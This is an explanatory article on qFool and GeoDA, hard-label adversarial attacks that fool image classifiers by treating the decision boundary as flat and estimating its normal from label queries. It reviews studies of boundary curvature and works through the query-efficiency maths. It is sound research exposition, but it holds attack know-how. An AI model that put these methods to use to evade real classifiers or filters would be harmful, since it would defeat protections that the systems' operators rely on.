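# Linearizing the decision boundary: the qFool and GeoDA hard-label attacks

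## Hard-label attacks and the flat-boundary approximation

qFool and GeoDA are two algorithms for fooling image classifiers. Both work when the attacker can see nothing of the classifier except the label it returns. Both also rely on a geometric simplification: close to a given image, they treat the surface that separates one label from another as flat. Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, introduced qFool at the computer vision conference ICCV. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, turned the idea into a more general framework, presented at the CVPR conference the following year.

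### What the attacker can see

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one class from a fixed list. The network computes a score for every class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Someone can make even a very accurate network output an absurd label by changing the pixel values slightly, in a carefully chosen pattern, while the picture looks the same to a person. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of a network called VGG-19, which might recognize a tiger cat perfectly and then, after such a change, label it a bus. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, the correctly classified original is the source image, and the change is the perturbation.

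How hard it is to find a perturbation depends on what the attacker can observe. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how each score responds to each pixel. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees only the outputs, including the scores. In a hard-label attack, also called a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the winning class. *GuidedRay* (2026), a recent attack of this kind, specifies that the attacker has no access to the architecture, parameters, gradients, raw scores, confidence values or training data. A query is one input sent to the classifier, together with the label it returns.

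Even small changes in a score are useful to an attacker. Suppose the score for "tiger cat" falls from 0.912 to 0.911 when the attacker brightens one pixel a little. That drop is a measurement of the gradient, and with enough such measurements the attacker can work out which way to push the image. With labels alone the same experiment yields nothing, because the classifier returns "tiger cat" both before and after the change. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) reduces the label to a function with two values, +1 if the altered image fools the classifier and −1 if it does not. A query therefore gives the attacker at most one bit, and less when the attacker could have predicted the answer, as is the case almost everywhere close to the source image. The answer is uncertain only near the decision boundary, so hard-label attacks of the kind discussed here spend most of their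 queries there.

Queries also take time, cost money, and may attract attention in large numbers. When Chen and colleagues wrote, Google's commercial image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, and they point out that an operator could treat a burst of near-identical images as fraud. So researchers usually judge a hard-label attack by the size of the perturbation it reaches after a fixed number of queries.

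### Images as points, perturbations as distances

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers in total. Scaling each number to lie between 0 and 1 and writing them all in one list gives a vector x, which is a point in a space of d = 150,528 dimensions. The perturbation v is a vector of the same dimension, and the altered image is x + v.

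Three measures of the size of v matter for these attacks. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, √(v₁² + … + v_d²). The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, |v₁| + … + |v_d|. The L-infinity norm is the largest single absolute change.

The three norms can give very different measures of a perturbation's size. Changing every one of the 150,528 values by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of about 3.88, an L1 norm of about 1,505 and an L-infinity norm of 0.01. Changing only 15 values, each by the full range from 0 to 1, gives almost the same L2 norm, about 3.87, but an L1 norm of 15 and an L-infinity norm of 1. The first perturbation shifts each value by two or three brightness levels out of 255, which is too small to notice, while the second produces a few conspicuous dots.

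Very small perturbations are often enough to change a network's label. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) attacked two networks trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The perturbations that changed the label had an average L2 norm of 0.27 percent of the image's norm on one network and 0.19 percent on the other. They had full access to the networks, whereas a hard-label attacker has to look for perturbations of that order without a gradient.

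### The boundary and the linearized problem

The classifier assigns a label to every point in the input space, which divides the space into regions. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. In a non-targeted attack, any wrong label counts as a success, so the region with the correct label is the clean side of the boundary and everything else is the adversarial side. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and only the region with that label is adversarial.

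The normal vector w at a point on a smooth boundary is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the adversarial side. Curvature describes how quickly the boundary bends away from the flat plane that touches it at that point. If a sphere of radius R fits the boundary locally, the curvature is κ = 1/R, so a large sphere means a nearly flat boundary and κ = 0 means a plane. After a move of length s along this plane, the gap between the boundary and the plane is roughly s²/(2R). How well the plane approximates the boundary therefore depends on the length of the move. With R = 100, a move of length 1 opens a gap of 0.005, while a move of length 20 opens a gap of about 2.

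A high-dimensional surface can bend by different amounts in different directions, and its mean curvature is the average over all directions along the surface. A surface with low mean curvature can still bend sharply in a few directions.

The non-targeted attacker's problem is now easy to state. Write k(x) for the label of x. The task is to

minimize ‖v‖ subject to k(x + v) ≠ k(x).

Solving it is another matter. The constraint has no formula the attacker could work with, and the region it describes may have any shape at all. Rahmati and colleagues therefore replace the boundary near the source image with a plane. They take some boundary point x_B, assume the boundary is the plane through x_B perpendicular to w, and

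minimize ‖v‖ subject to w·(x + v − x_B) = 0.

The dot stands for the sum of the products of matching coordinates, which is zero when two vectors are perpendicular. So the constraint requires x + v to lie on the plane. In this linearized problem, the attacker has to learn only one point and one direction instead of an entire surface. The next section covers the evidence that justifies this step, which is that decision boundaries bend little near ordinary images.

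For the L2 norm, the linearized problem can be solved with elementary geometry. The constraint is w·v = r, where r = w·(x_B − x) is positive because w points away from the clean side. Any v that satisfies it has the form r·w + u, where u is parallel to the plane and so contributes nothing to w·v. By Pythagoras, ‖v‖² = r² + ‖u‖², which is smallest when u is zero. The minimal perturbation is therefore r·w, the nearest boundary point is x + r·w, and the minimal distance is r.

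For a two-dimensional example, suppose the source image is at x = (0, 0), the normal is w = (0.6, 0.8), and the attacker has found the boundary point x_B = (5, 0). Then r = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, and the nearest boundary point is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). This point lies on the boundary because 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 3. Moving to it shortens the perturbation from 5 to 3. The rest of the original perturbation, from (1.8, 2.4) to (5, 0), has length 4 and runs along the boundary, so it did not help the attacker reach the boundary.

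*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) measures how good a direction is by a standard quantity, the distance from the source image to the boundary along that direction. If the boundary is flat and the direction is a unit vector u with w·u > 0, that distance is r/(w·u). In the example, the direction (1, 0) gives 3/0.6 = 5, as it should. In 150,528 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to w, with |w·u| typically around 1/√d, or 1/388. Half of all random directions lead away from a flat boundary, and along the rest the boundary is typically hundreds of times farther away than its nearest point, so it is worth using thousands of queries to estimate the normal.

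### Finding a point on the boundary

Finding x_B takes few queries by comparison. In the non-targeted case, Liu and colleagues add random Gaussian noise to the source image, trying different noise scales until the label changes, with one query per attempt. The result is usually a visibly noisy image well inside the adversarial side, but the attacker now has two points with different labels, and the label must change somewhere on the straight line between them.

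Binary search finds where the line crosses the boundary. The attacker queries the midpoint of the line. If the midpoint still has the correct label, it replaces the clean end; otherwise it replaces the adversarial end. Each query therefore halves the gap. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the noisy image sits at (7, 0). The midpoints are (3.5, 0), which is clean, (5.25, 0), which is adversarial, (4.375, 0) and (4.8125, 0), which are both clean, and (5.03, 0), which is adversarial. These five queries narrow the crossing to between 4.81 and 5.03, and the true value is 5.

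After k queries, the gap is 2^(−k) of its original length. For the L2 norm, Chen and colleagues stop their search when the gap falls below d^(−3/2) of the starting distance, a strict tolerance that takes 26 queries to reach when d = 150,528. An attack that repeated the search ten times would use about 260 queries. The query budgets in Rahmati and colleagues' main tests range from 1,000 to 20,000.

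The search finds one point where the label changes along that line, but the line may cross the boundary at other points too. The search also never lands exactly on the boundary, as Chen and colleagues note. Rahmati and colleagues keep the adversarial end of the final gap, so their x_B is always a working adversarial example, though a poor one. Its small offset from the boundary matters when the attacker chooses how much noise to use in estimating the normal.

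For a targeted attack, Liu and colleagues start from any real image of the target class and search along the line between it and the source image. They do not start from random noise because, although it might change the classifier's label for a school bus, they consider it almost impossible that it would change the label to a chosen class such as sunflower.

### Two forerunners

DeepFool, the white-box attack from 2015, linearized classifiers before qFool did, using true gradients. At the current image, it replaces the difference between each rival class's score and the original class's score with a linear function, which turns each stretch of boundary into a plane. It computes the distance to every plane, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three rounds were usually enough. They did not claim that the result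 is always the smallest possible perturbation, since the procedure is greedy. With two classes, each step is the formula r·w from above, with the distance and direction computed from the score and its gradient, neither of which is available to a hard-label attacker.

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues showed that an attacker who sees only labels can do almost as well. It starts from an image that is already adversarial, such as uniform noise, and walks randomly along the boundary. At each step, it tries a random move that keeps the distance to the source image unchanged. If the image is still adversarial, the attack adds a small move towards the source image and tests again. It discards any move that fails.

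This method already uses flatness to check its step size. About half of all random sideways moves should stay adversarial next to a flat boundary. When far fewer do, the steps are too long to treat the boundary as flat, and the attack shortens them.

The Boundary Attack's perturbations were competitive with those of white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network, the median squared perturbation per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ for DeepFool. But Brendel and colleagues counted about 1.2 million predictions per image for the Boundary Attack, while DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. They added that far fewer predictions are enough if the perturbation only has to be invisible to people. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the inefficiency to the attack discarding moves that land on the clean side, even though the labels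 of those moves give some information about where the boundary runs.

qFool and GeoDA put that information to use. Two of DeepFool's three authors, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and Pascal Frossard, are also authors of both later papers, and the family resemblance is plain: find the normal, then move along it. The difference is that the normal now comes from the labels of many noisy copies of a boundary point. In qFool this estimate consumes the vast majority of the queries.

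HopSkipJumpAttack, which appeared in the same year as qFool, also estimates a normal from labels, but it then steps from the boundary point deeper into the adversarial side and searches back towards the source image. GeoDA and the non-targeted version of qFool start at the source image and search along the estimated normal until the label changes, which is ideal if the boundary is a plane. *CGBA* (2023), a later attack designed for curved boundaries, draws the same distinction and groups qFool's targeted version with HopSkipJumpAttack. In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the flat approximation makes qFool and GeoDA efficient but inevitably fails in narrow regions where the boundary bends sharply.

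## How flat the decision boundaries of neural networks are

The qFool and GeoDA papers both justify the flat-boundary approximation by citing two earlier studies, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard also co-wrote. One study infers low curvature from how networks respond to random perturbations, and the other computes curvatures from the networks' derivatives.

### Flatness inferred from random perturbations

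In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) derived a measurable consequence of a flat decision boundary, then checked whether real networks showed it.

Their definition of curvature uses the largest balls that fit against the boundary between two classes. Each point on the boundary has two such balls, one on each side, that touch the boundary at that point without crossing it. The curvature of the boundary is 1 divided by the smallest radius among all these balls. This definition is strict because a single tight bend makes the curvature large, however far the bend is from the source image.

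Fawzi and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary when the perturbation must stay within a random subspace of m directions. If the boundary is flat, the projection of the unit normal w onto the subspace has length about √(m/d), so the shortest allowed perturbation has length about r·√(d/m). When m is one hundredth of d, that is ten times the minimal distance r. They proved that a boundary with curvature κ obeys nearly the same rule as long as κ·r is below roughly 0.2·m/d. For m = d/100, the radius of curvature must therefore be at least about 500r. The requirement is strict because the perturbation is long: over a distance of 10r, a boundary with radius 500r curves away from its tangent plane by 0.1r.

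They then divided the measured distance by r·√(d/m), so that a flat boundary would give 1, and averaged this ratio over 1,000 images, using a new random subspace for each. For both VGG-F and VGG-19, two ImageNet networks, the average was 1.00 at m = d/4 and 1.04 at m = d/100. At m = d/100, the average for LeNet, a much smaller network, was 1.05 on handwritten digits and 1.10 on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

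The theorem shows that low curvature produces these ratios but doesn't rule out other causes, so the experiment supports flatness without proving it. If the whole 4 percent excess on ImageNet came from a boundary bending evenly away from the source image, its radius would be about 1,300r by a rough calculation. This estimate describes only typical directions. A random direction in 150,528 dimensions has almost no component along any particular hundred of them, so the boundary could bend sharply in a hundred directions and barely change the ratio.

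Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices of the boundary instead of estimating their strict curvature numerically, because it is hard to approximate in high dimensions. Each slice contained the minimal perturbation and a random direction. In these slices the boundary was close to straight except at junctions, where the boundaries with two different classes meet at a corner. Their theorem does not cover the junctions, because it applies to one pair of classes at a time. A non-targeted attack has to deal with them, because its adversarial side is the union of all the wrong classes.

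### Mostly flat, with a few sharp bends

The second study looked at all directions at once. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found the nearest boundary point to each. They did this for LeNet and for another small network called NiN. Let F be the difference between the scores of the two classes that meet at the boundary, so that F = 0 on it. The curvature at a boundary point z in a direction v along the surface is

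κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² · ‖∇F‖),

where ∇F is the gradient of F and H is its matrix of second derivatives. The numerator measures how quickly F bends in direction v. Dividing by the length of the gradient turns this into the bending of the surface F = 0.

The first principal curvature at a boundary point is the greatest curvature in any direction. The second is the greatest among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so each boundary point has 3,071 principal curvatures. In both networks, the large majority were close to zero, and a small number were clearly positive or negative.

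The mean curvature of such a surface can be far below its largest curvature. Suppose 50 of the 3,071 principal curvatures equal 1 and the rest are zero. The largest curvature corresponds to a radius of 1, while the mean is 50/3,071, or about 0.016, which corresponds to a radius of about 61. A move of length 0.5 in one of the 50 curved directions opens a gap of 0.125 between the boundary and its tangent plane. The same move in a random direction along the surface opens an expected gap of about 0.002. Curvatures of opposite sign can also cancel, so a saddle-shaped boundary may bend strongly and still have a mean curvature of zero.

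qFool and GeoDA estimate the normal using random noise, so the mean curvature of the boundary is the relevant figure for that step. A search in one chosen direction depends on the curvature in that direction, which may be far from the mean.

In theory, depth can bend a decision boundary severely in some directions. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), Ben Poole and colleagues studied networks with random weights and found that some of the principal curvatures grow exponentially with the number of layers. These networks were untrained, so the result does not give the curvature of a trained classifier's boundary.

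The sharp directions matter more to an attacker than their small number suggests, because they overlap heavily with the directions in which small changes fool the network. In the 2018 study, Fawzi and colleagues took the most curved directions from 100 training images and extracted 200 that these images shared. The boundary near other images was also unusually curved along the leading ones. The researchers then measured how much of a perturbation's length lies within these 200 directions. The share was 0.25 for random noise, about what chance predicts, but for adversarial perturbations it was 0.64 on LeNet and 0.60 on NiN.

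*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) notes, however, that principal directions strictly belong to a single boundary point, and that the tangent planes at different points need not coincide. The curvature of a "shared" direction is an average over many points, and the boundary's curvature near any one image may differ from it.

Most of the curvature that Fawzi and colleagues found near natural images was negative, which in their work means that the boundary bends away from the source image. The same boundary bends around an adversarial image just on the other side, so the sign reverses. On LeNet and NiN, the sign of the mean curvature correctly separated original from perturbed images in 93 to 97 percent of cases. In an earlier version of the same study, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a detector on this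 difference and tested it on three ImageNet networks. Its accuracy was more than 95 percent on one of them, GoogLeNet, which is indirect evidence that the asymmetry extends to large networks. The detector worked best for very small perturbations, and its accuracy fell when the perturbations were multiplied by two or five.

### Curvature of a surface made of flat pieces

The formula above is difficult to apply to many networks. Most image classifiers of this period use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. As long as the same units stay active, the network's scores are linear functions of the pixels. The image space therefore divides into very many regions, and inside each one the boundary between two classes is a piece of a plane.

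The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero at almost every point, so its decision boundary has zero curvature except where its flat pieces join. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) defines the curvature between two adjacent regions as the angle between their planes. It also derives that the boundary bends more in regions where few ReLU units are active than in regions where most are.

The decision boundary of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces, so curvature in the ordinary sense describes it only at scales larger than a piece. The same is true of a polygon with 100 equal sides drawn in a circle of radius 10. Each side is straight and about 0.63 long, and each corner turns by 3.6 degrees, or 0.063 radians. The curvature along a single side is zero, but over many sides the polygon turns 0.063 radians per 0.63 of length, which gives 0.1, the curvature of the circle. A measured curvature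 for a ReLU network therefore depends on how far apart the measuring points are. Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-authors dealt with this by comparing gradients at points a finite distance apart.

### A newer measurement, and the effect of adversarial training

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, avoided the difficulty by replacing ReLU with ELU, whose output follows an exponential curve for negative inputs, and retraining the networks. This hardly affected accuracy, but the boundaries they measured are not exactly those of the standard networks. Their main curvature results come from ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using 50 test images and ten directions per image.

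They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples as well as normal images. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of ordinary test images, and moved it farther from the images. The networks with ordinary training tended to have negative mean curvature near natural images, as in the 2018 study.

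Paiton and colleagues also found that the boundary was comparatively flat within random subspaces and curved notably more within subspaces spanned by adversarial perturbations. This fits the earlier finding that the boundary bends most in the directions that fool the network. The two training methods differed less within the random subspaces.

Another of their experiments shows more directly that the boundary is not a single plane. For each image, they searched for the shortest adversarial perturbation, then for the shortest one perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until they had 50. If the boundary were one plane and the first perturbation ran along its normal, every later direction would be parallel to the plane and would never reach it. On the ordinary network, however, perturbations of length 0.1 in the first direction cut accuracy from 95 to 51 percent, and perturbations of length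 0.25 in the tenth direction cut it to about 10 percent. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes for any image, so one plane per wrong class could not account for 50 perpendicular directions either. The boundary must bend, or have several separate sheets close to the image. Fifty directions are less than 2 percent of the 3,072 available, so the boundary could still be flat in most directions.

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier curvature formulas are wrong, which would weaken the 2018 results. They test the formulas on a sphere of radius R, where every principal curvature should be 1/R. The formula used in *Exponential expressivity* returns an extra zero for the direction perpendicular to the surface, which accounts for the whole error they report. A formula in Moosavi-Dezfooli's doctoral thesis, which matches the one in the 2018 study, performs far worse because it does not scale the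 gradient to length 1. But the 2018 paper describes the matrix as a projection, which is true only if the gradient has length 1, and the paper keeps only the nonzero values. The error may therefore be in the notation rather than the computation. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier work may have computed correct curvatures.

They also found that the training method affected curvature much more than the architecture did. But both of their CIFAR-10 architectures, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70, are convolutional, so the comparison provides little evidence about vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. *CGBA* includes attacks on a vision transformer but reports no curvature for it.

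Research on adversarial training often refers to the curvature of the loss function, the number that training tries to reduce. This curvature describes how quickly the loss's gradient changes as the image changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-authors used it in a 2019 paper on curvature regularization, a training method that makes the loss less curved. Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, stresses that it is different from the curvature of the boundary. For example, a linear classifier with two classes has an exactly flat boundary, but its usual loss, log(1 + e^(−F)), is a curved function of F, so measuring the curvature of the loss does not replace measuring that of the boundary.

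### Targeted and non-targeted boundaries

None of these studies measured the boundary in targeted attacks. *CGBA* makes a small visual comparison of five randomly chosen non-targeted cases and five targeted ones. It uses 400 queries to estimate the normal at an initial boundary point, then traces the boundary in the plane containing that normal and the line from the source image to the boundary point. The non-targeted boundaries were nearly straight, while the targeted ones were strongly curved and enclosed narrow adversarial regions.

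This evidence is weak on its own because it consists of ten pictures and no numbers, but the difference has a plausible explanation. An image is in the target region only if the target class scores higher than every other class. ImageNet has 999 other classes, so the edge of the region may consist of many pairwise boundaries that meet at corners.

Sun quantified the comparison using only labels. The method works during an attack, in the same kind of plane as the slices, and rescales distances so that the source image is at (0, 0) and the current boundary point is at (1, 0). *CGBA*'s search supplies a second boundary point. Sun assumed that the boundary between the two points is an arc of a circle. Many circles pass through both points, and each has a different point nearest to the source image. A binary search along the curve of these nearest points finds where the label changes, which determines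 the circle.

Suppose the second boundary point is at (0.5, 0.5) and the search finds the nearest point in the direction (2, 1) from the source. The circle's centre must then be at (1, 0.5), because that point lies in the same direction and is equally far from both boundary points. The radius is 0.5, so the estimated curvature is 2.

Because of the rescaling, this curvature is relative to the distance from the source image. A value of 2 means that the radius of curvature is half the current perturbation's length, whatever that length is. Sun reports averages of the logarithm of the curvature. These must be natural logarithms, since Sun discards curvatures above 1,000 and a base-10 average of 3.44 would correspond to a curvature of about 2,750.

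For targeted attacks on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, the average was between 3.24 and 3.44 at distances from 30 to 80, which corresponds to a radius of about 1/26 to 1/31 of the distance. Three adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks had averages from 0.17 to 2.36, or radii from 0.84 to 0.09 of the distance. Training with random noise, which is used for a defence called randomized smoothing, also lowered the curvature, and with the strongest noise the average was between −0.07 and 0.48. Networks trained to withstand ordinary image corruption, such as blur, stayed close to the standard one, at 2.68 to 3.29.

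Sun concludes that lower curvature goes with greater robustness to adversarial examples. The difference in curvature between standard and adversarially trained networks is clear at every distance, but curvature matches robustness less closely among the adversarially trained networks. On ImageNet, the second most robust of these three had the most curved boundary in four of the five distance ranges.

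The estimates also depend on a noisy estimate of the normal, which determines the plane in which Sun fits the circle. In a test on CIFAR-10, this normal differed from a separate estimate made within the plane by 48 degrees when Sun started with 10 queries and by 38 degrees with 40. The average log curvature fell from 1.79 to 1.49 over the same range, so a better normal led to a flatter slice. Curvature therefore changed by a factor of about 1.35, whereas the standard and adversarially trained ImageNet networks differ by a factor of at least 2.9 at any given distance. The absolute values are less certain, because Sun's main comparison gives −0.63 for targeted boundaries of a standard CIFAR-10 network at distances between 1 and 2, far below the values from this test.

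The method uses only circles that bulge towards the source image, so it cannot detect a boundary that wraps around the source. It is also limited because a circle through two points cannot have a radius smaller than half the gap between them. A relative curvature of 25 is therefore possible only if the gap between the two boundary points is at most 8 percent of the source distance, so Sun's high values describe bends over short stretches of boundary.

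An appendix compares targeted and non-targeted attacks on standard classifiers, using 50 pairs of images. These are the ImageNet results, with each average converted to a radius:

| L2 distance from source | Targeted: mean log curvature | Targeted: radius ÷ distance | Non-targeted: mean log curvature | Non-targeted: radius ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 2.23 | 0.11 | −0.67 | 1.95 |
| 10–20 | 2.43 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
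| 20–30 | 2.93 | 0.05 | −0.37 | 1.45 |
| 30–40 | 3.24 | 0.04 | −0.89 | 2.44 |

Targeted boundaries were also more curved on CIFAR-10, by a smaller margin. Part of the trend in the targeted column comes from the units. At distances between 10 and 40, the radius stays at about 1.3 or 1.4, and the relative curvature rises mainly because the source image is farther away. The same curvature matters less once an attack has reduced the perturbation, and *CGBA* likewise reports that the boundary looks flatter from the source image when the boundary point is a good one.

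The non-targeted figures are much lower, as in the slices, but they still describe a curved boundary. If the radius of curvature is twice the distance to the source, moving sideways by that distance opens a gap a quarter as long between the boundary and its tangent plane. The 2016 experiment allowed a radius of more than a thousand times the minimal distance. The two results are compatible because the 2016 experiment averaged over random directions around the nearest boundary point, while Sun's slices start at whatever boundary point the attack has reached and contain the direction in which the attack is about to move.

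## Estimating the normal vector from labels

qFool and GeoDA estimate the normal vector in the same way. The attacker draws N random noise vectors η₁, …, η_N, adds each one to the boundary point x_B, and queries the result. Each noise vector then receives a sign: ρᵢ = +1 if the label is wrong and ρᵢ = −1 if it is right. The estimate is the signed sum, scaled to length 1:

ŵ = Σ ρᵢηᵢ / ‖Σ ρᵢηᵢ‖.

The minus sign reverses every noise vector that landed on the clean side, so that it points towards the adversarial side like the rest.

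### Why the boundary components cancel

Take the two-dimensional example again, with w = (0.6, 0.8), and measure everything from the boundary point. The direction along the boundary is (−0.8, 0.6). Suppose the attacker tries four noise vectors:

| Noise vector | Label | Signed vector | Part along w | Part along the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | wrong | (1, 0.5) | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| (−1, 1) | wrong | (−1, 1) | 0.20 | 1.40 |
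| (0.5, −1) | right | (−0.5, 1) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (−1, −0.2) | right | (1, 0.2) | 0.76 | −0.68 |
| Sum | | (0.5, 2.7) | 2.46 | 1.22 |

The parts along w are all positive and add up, while the parts along the boundary have mixed signs and partly cancel. After four queries, the sum is within about 26 degrees of the true normal.

The same split works in any number of dimensions. Each noise vector is ηᵢ = (w·ηᵢ)w + uᵢ, where uᵢ is parallel to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the label is wrong exactly when w·ηᵢ is positive, so the signed vector is |w·ηᵢ|w + ρᵢuᵢ. With Gaussian noise, uᵢ is independent of w·ηᵢ and therefore of the sign ρᵢ. Since uᵢ is also as likely to point one way as the opposite way, ρᵢuᵢ averages to zero.

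The average of the other part follows from a short integral. If every coordinate of the noise has standard deviation σ, then w·η is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, because Gaussian noise looks the same from every direction. The mean of its absolute value is

2 ∫₀^∞ t · e^(−t²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)) dt = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ.

Each signed noise vector therefore has mean √(2/π)·σ·w, which points exactly along the normal. Liu and colleagues use noise vectors of equal length instead of Gaussian ones, but this makes almost no difference because the length of a Gaussian vector in 150,528 dimensions rarely differs from 388σ by as much as one percent.

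Rahmati and colleagues derive the mean differently, by treating the noise vectors that fooled the classifier as samples from a truncated normal distribution, a bell-shaped cloud with everything on one side of a plane cut away. The vectors that did not fool it come from the other half of the cloud. Multiplying them by −1 moves them into the first half, so all N queries help estimate the mean of one distribution.

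Their Lemma 1 gives that mean for noise with any covariance matrix Σ, a table that records how strongly the noise varies in each direction and how its coordinates vary together:

μ = c₁Σw.

They set c₁ to the standard normal density at zero divided by the probability of the remaining half, which is again √(2/π). In general, c₁ should also include a factor of 1/√(wᵀΣw), so their value gives the right length only when wᵀΣw = 1. The omission doesn't affect the attack, which uses only the direction of the estimate and scales its length to 1. The estimate points along Σw, which has the same direction as w when the noise is equally strong in all directions.

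### How accurate the estimate is

The cancellation along the boundary is never complete. Averaging N signed vectors leaves a residue of about σ/√N in each direction parallel to the boundary, and there are d − 1 such directions. By Pythagoras, the residues together have a length of about σ√(d/N). The part along the normal stays at about σ√(2/π). The ratio of the two is the tangent of the angle θ between ŵ and w, so

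cos θ ≈ 1/√(1 + πd/(2N)).

If the boundary is perfectly flat, the noise scale σ has no effect, because only the direction of a noise vector affects its label. On a real boundary, the scale matters a good deal.

A search from the source image along ŵ reaches a flat boundary after a distance of r/cos θ. For an image with d = 150,528, the formula gives:

| Queries N | cos θ | Angle θ | Distance along ŵ ÷ minimal distance |
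|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 86° | 15.4 |
| 5,000 | 0.144 | 82° | 6.9 |
| 20,000 | 0.279 | 74° | 3.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.545 | 57° | 1.8 |
| 236,000 | 0.707 | 45° | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.899 | 26° | 1.1 |

These estimates are poor. After 1,000 queries, ŵ is almost perpendicular to the direction it is supposed to approximate. But the angle hardly depends on the random noise, so two attackers who drew different noise would both end up within a fraction of a degree of 86°, even though their estimates would be nearly perpendicular to each other.

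The estimate is still far better than a random direction, for which |cos θ| is typically about 1/388. With N = 1,000 and σ = 1, the average has a component of 0.80 along the normal, 25 times its typical component of 0.032 along any one direction in the boundary. But the boundary has 150,527 dimensions, and the components along them have a combined length of 12.3, so the average lies mostly along the boundary. Even so, the boundary is 25 times closer along the estimate than it typically is along a random direction.

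When N is small compared with d, the cosine is close to √(2N/(πd)), so it grows with the square root of the number of queries. An attacker therefore needs four times as many queries to halve the distance. Even a single query helps, because it shows which of two opposite directions leads to the boundary.

Choosing the best of many random directions would be impractical, because the probability that one random direction is as well aligned as the estimate from 1,000 queries is about one in 10¹⁴⁰. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* proves a similar result for random vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1. The number of such vectors needed to guarantee an alignment of ζ, with any fixed probability, grows exponentially in dζ². Averaging needs far fewer queries because every answer contributes to the estimate, including the answers for badly aligned noise vectors.

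The number of queries needed depends largely on the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, 1,000 queries reduce the angle to 65° and the search distance to 2.4 times the minimum. For the larger images, the formula also relies on the boundary staying flat over a long distance, because a search that travels 15 times the minimal distance reaches the boundary about 15 times the minimal distance away from the nearest boundary point.

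### GeoDA's error bound

Rahmati and colleagues describe the accuracy of the estimate by a bound on its error, their Lemma 2. Let μ̄_N be the average of the N signed noise vectors before scaling, and let R be the covariance matrix of one such vector. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖μ̄_N − μ‖ ≤ √(Tr(R)/N) + √(2λ_max·log(1/δ)/N).

The trace Tr(R) is the sum of the variances in all d coordinates, and λ_max is the largest variance in any direction. The lemma holds for any finite number of queries N, whereas the central limit theorem gives a guarantee only as N goes to infinity. Applying the lemma required showing that cutting a Gaussian distribution in half does not make its tails heavier.

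For noise with σ = 1, R equals the identity matrix minus (2/π)wwᵀ. Signed noise varies less along the normal than in other directions, because its component there is always positive. The trace is d − 2/π, as Rahmati and colleagues find in their supplement. The largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is 1, but they put it at no more than 1 − 2/π, which is the smallest eigenvalue (the variance along w). The error is harmless because the trace dominates the bound.

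At 95 percent confidence, the error bound is about 390/√N, while the mean that the attacker is estimating has a length of 0.80. At 20,000 queries, the bound allows an error of 2.8, about three and a half times the length of the mean. The first term alone exceeds that length until N passes πd/2, or roughly 236,000, and the second term raises this threshold to about 239,000. With fewer queries, the lemma does not rule out an estimate that points away from the adversarial side.

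The error is about as long as the bound allows, but the bound is uninformative because it limits only the error's length, not its direction. Nearly all of the error lies parallel to the boundary, where it lengthens the search but does not reverse it. The angle formula takes this into account, so it gives a useful answer at 1,000 queries, while the lemma does not. At 236,000 queries, where the bound first becomes informative, the formula gives an angle of 45°.

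### Recovering the normal exactly

If the boundary is flat, an attacker can also measure its normal one coordinate at a time, to almost any precision. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, showed how to do this for linear classifiers, using spam filters as an example. Their attacker starts with a message the filter blocks and one it lets through, then changes the first message's features to match the second's, one at a time. The label must eventually flip, and the change that flips it identifies a feature with a nonzero weight. A binary search on that feature finds a message that the filter only just lets through. The attacker then moves this message a fixed step away from the boundary, so that it stays on the same side at a known distance.

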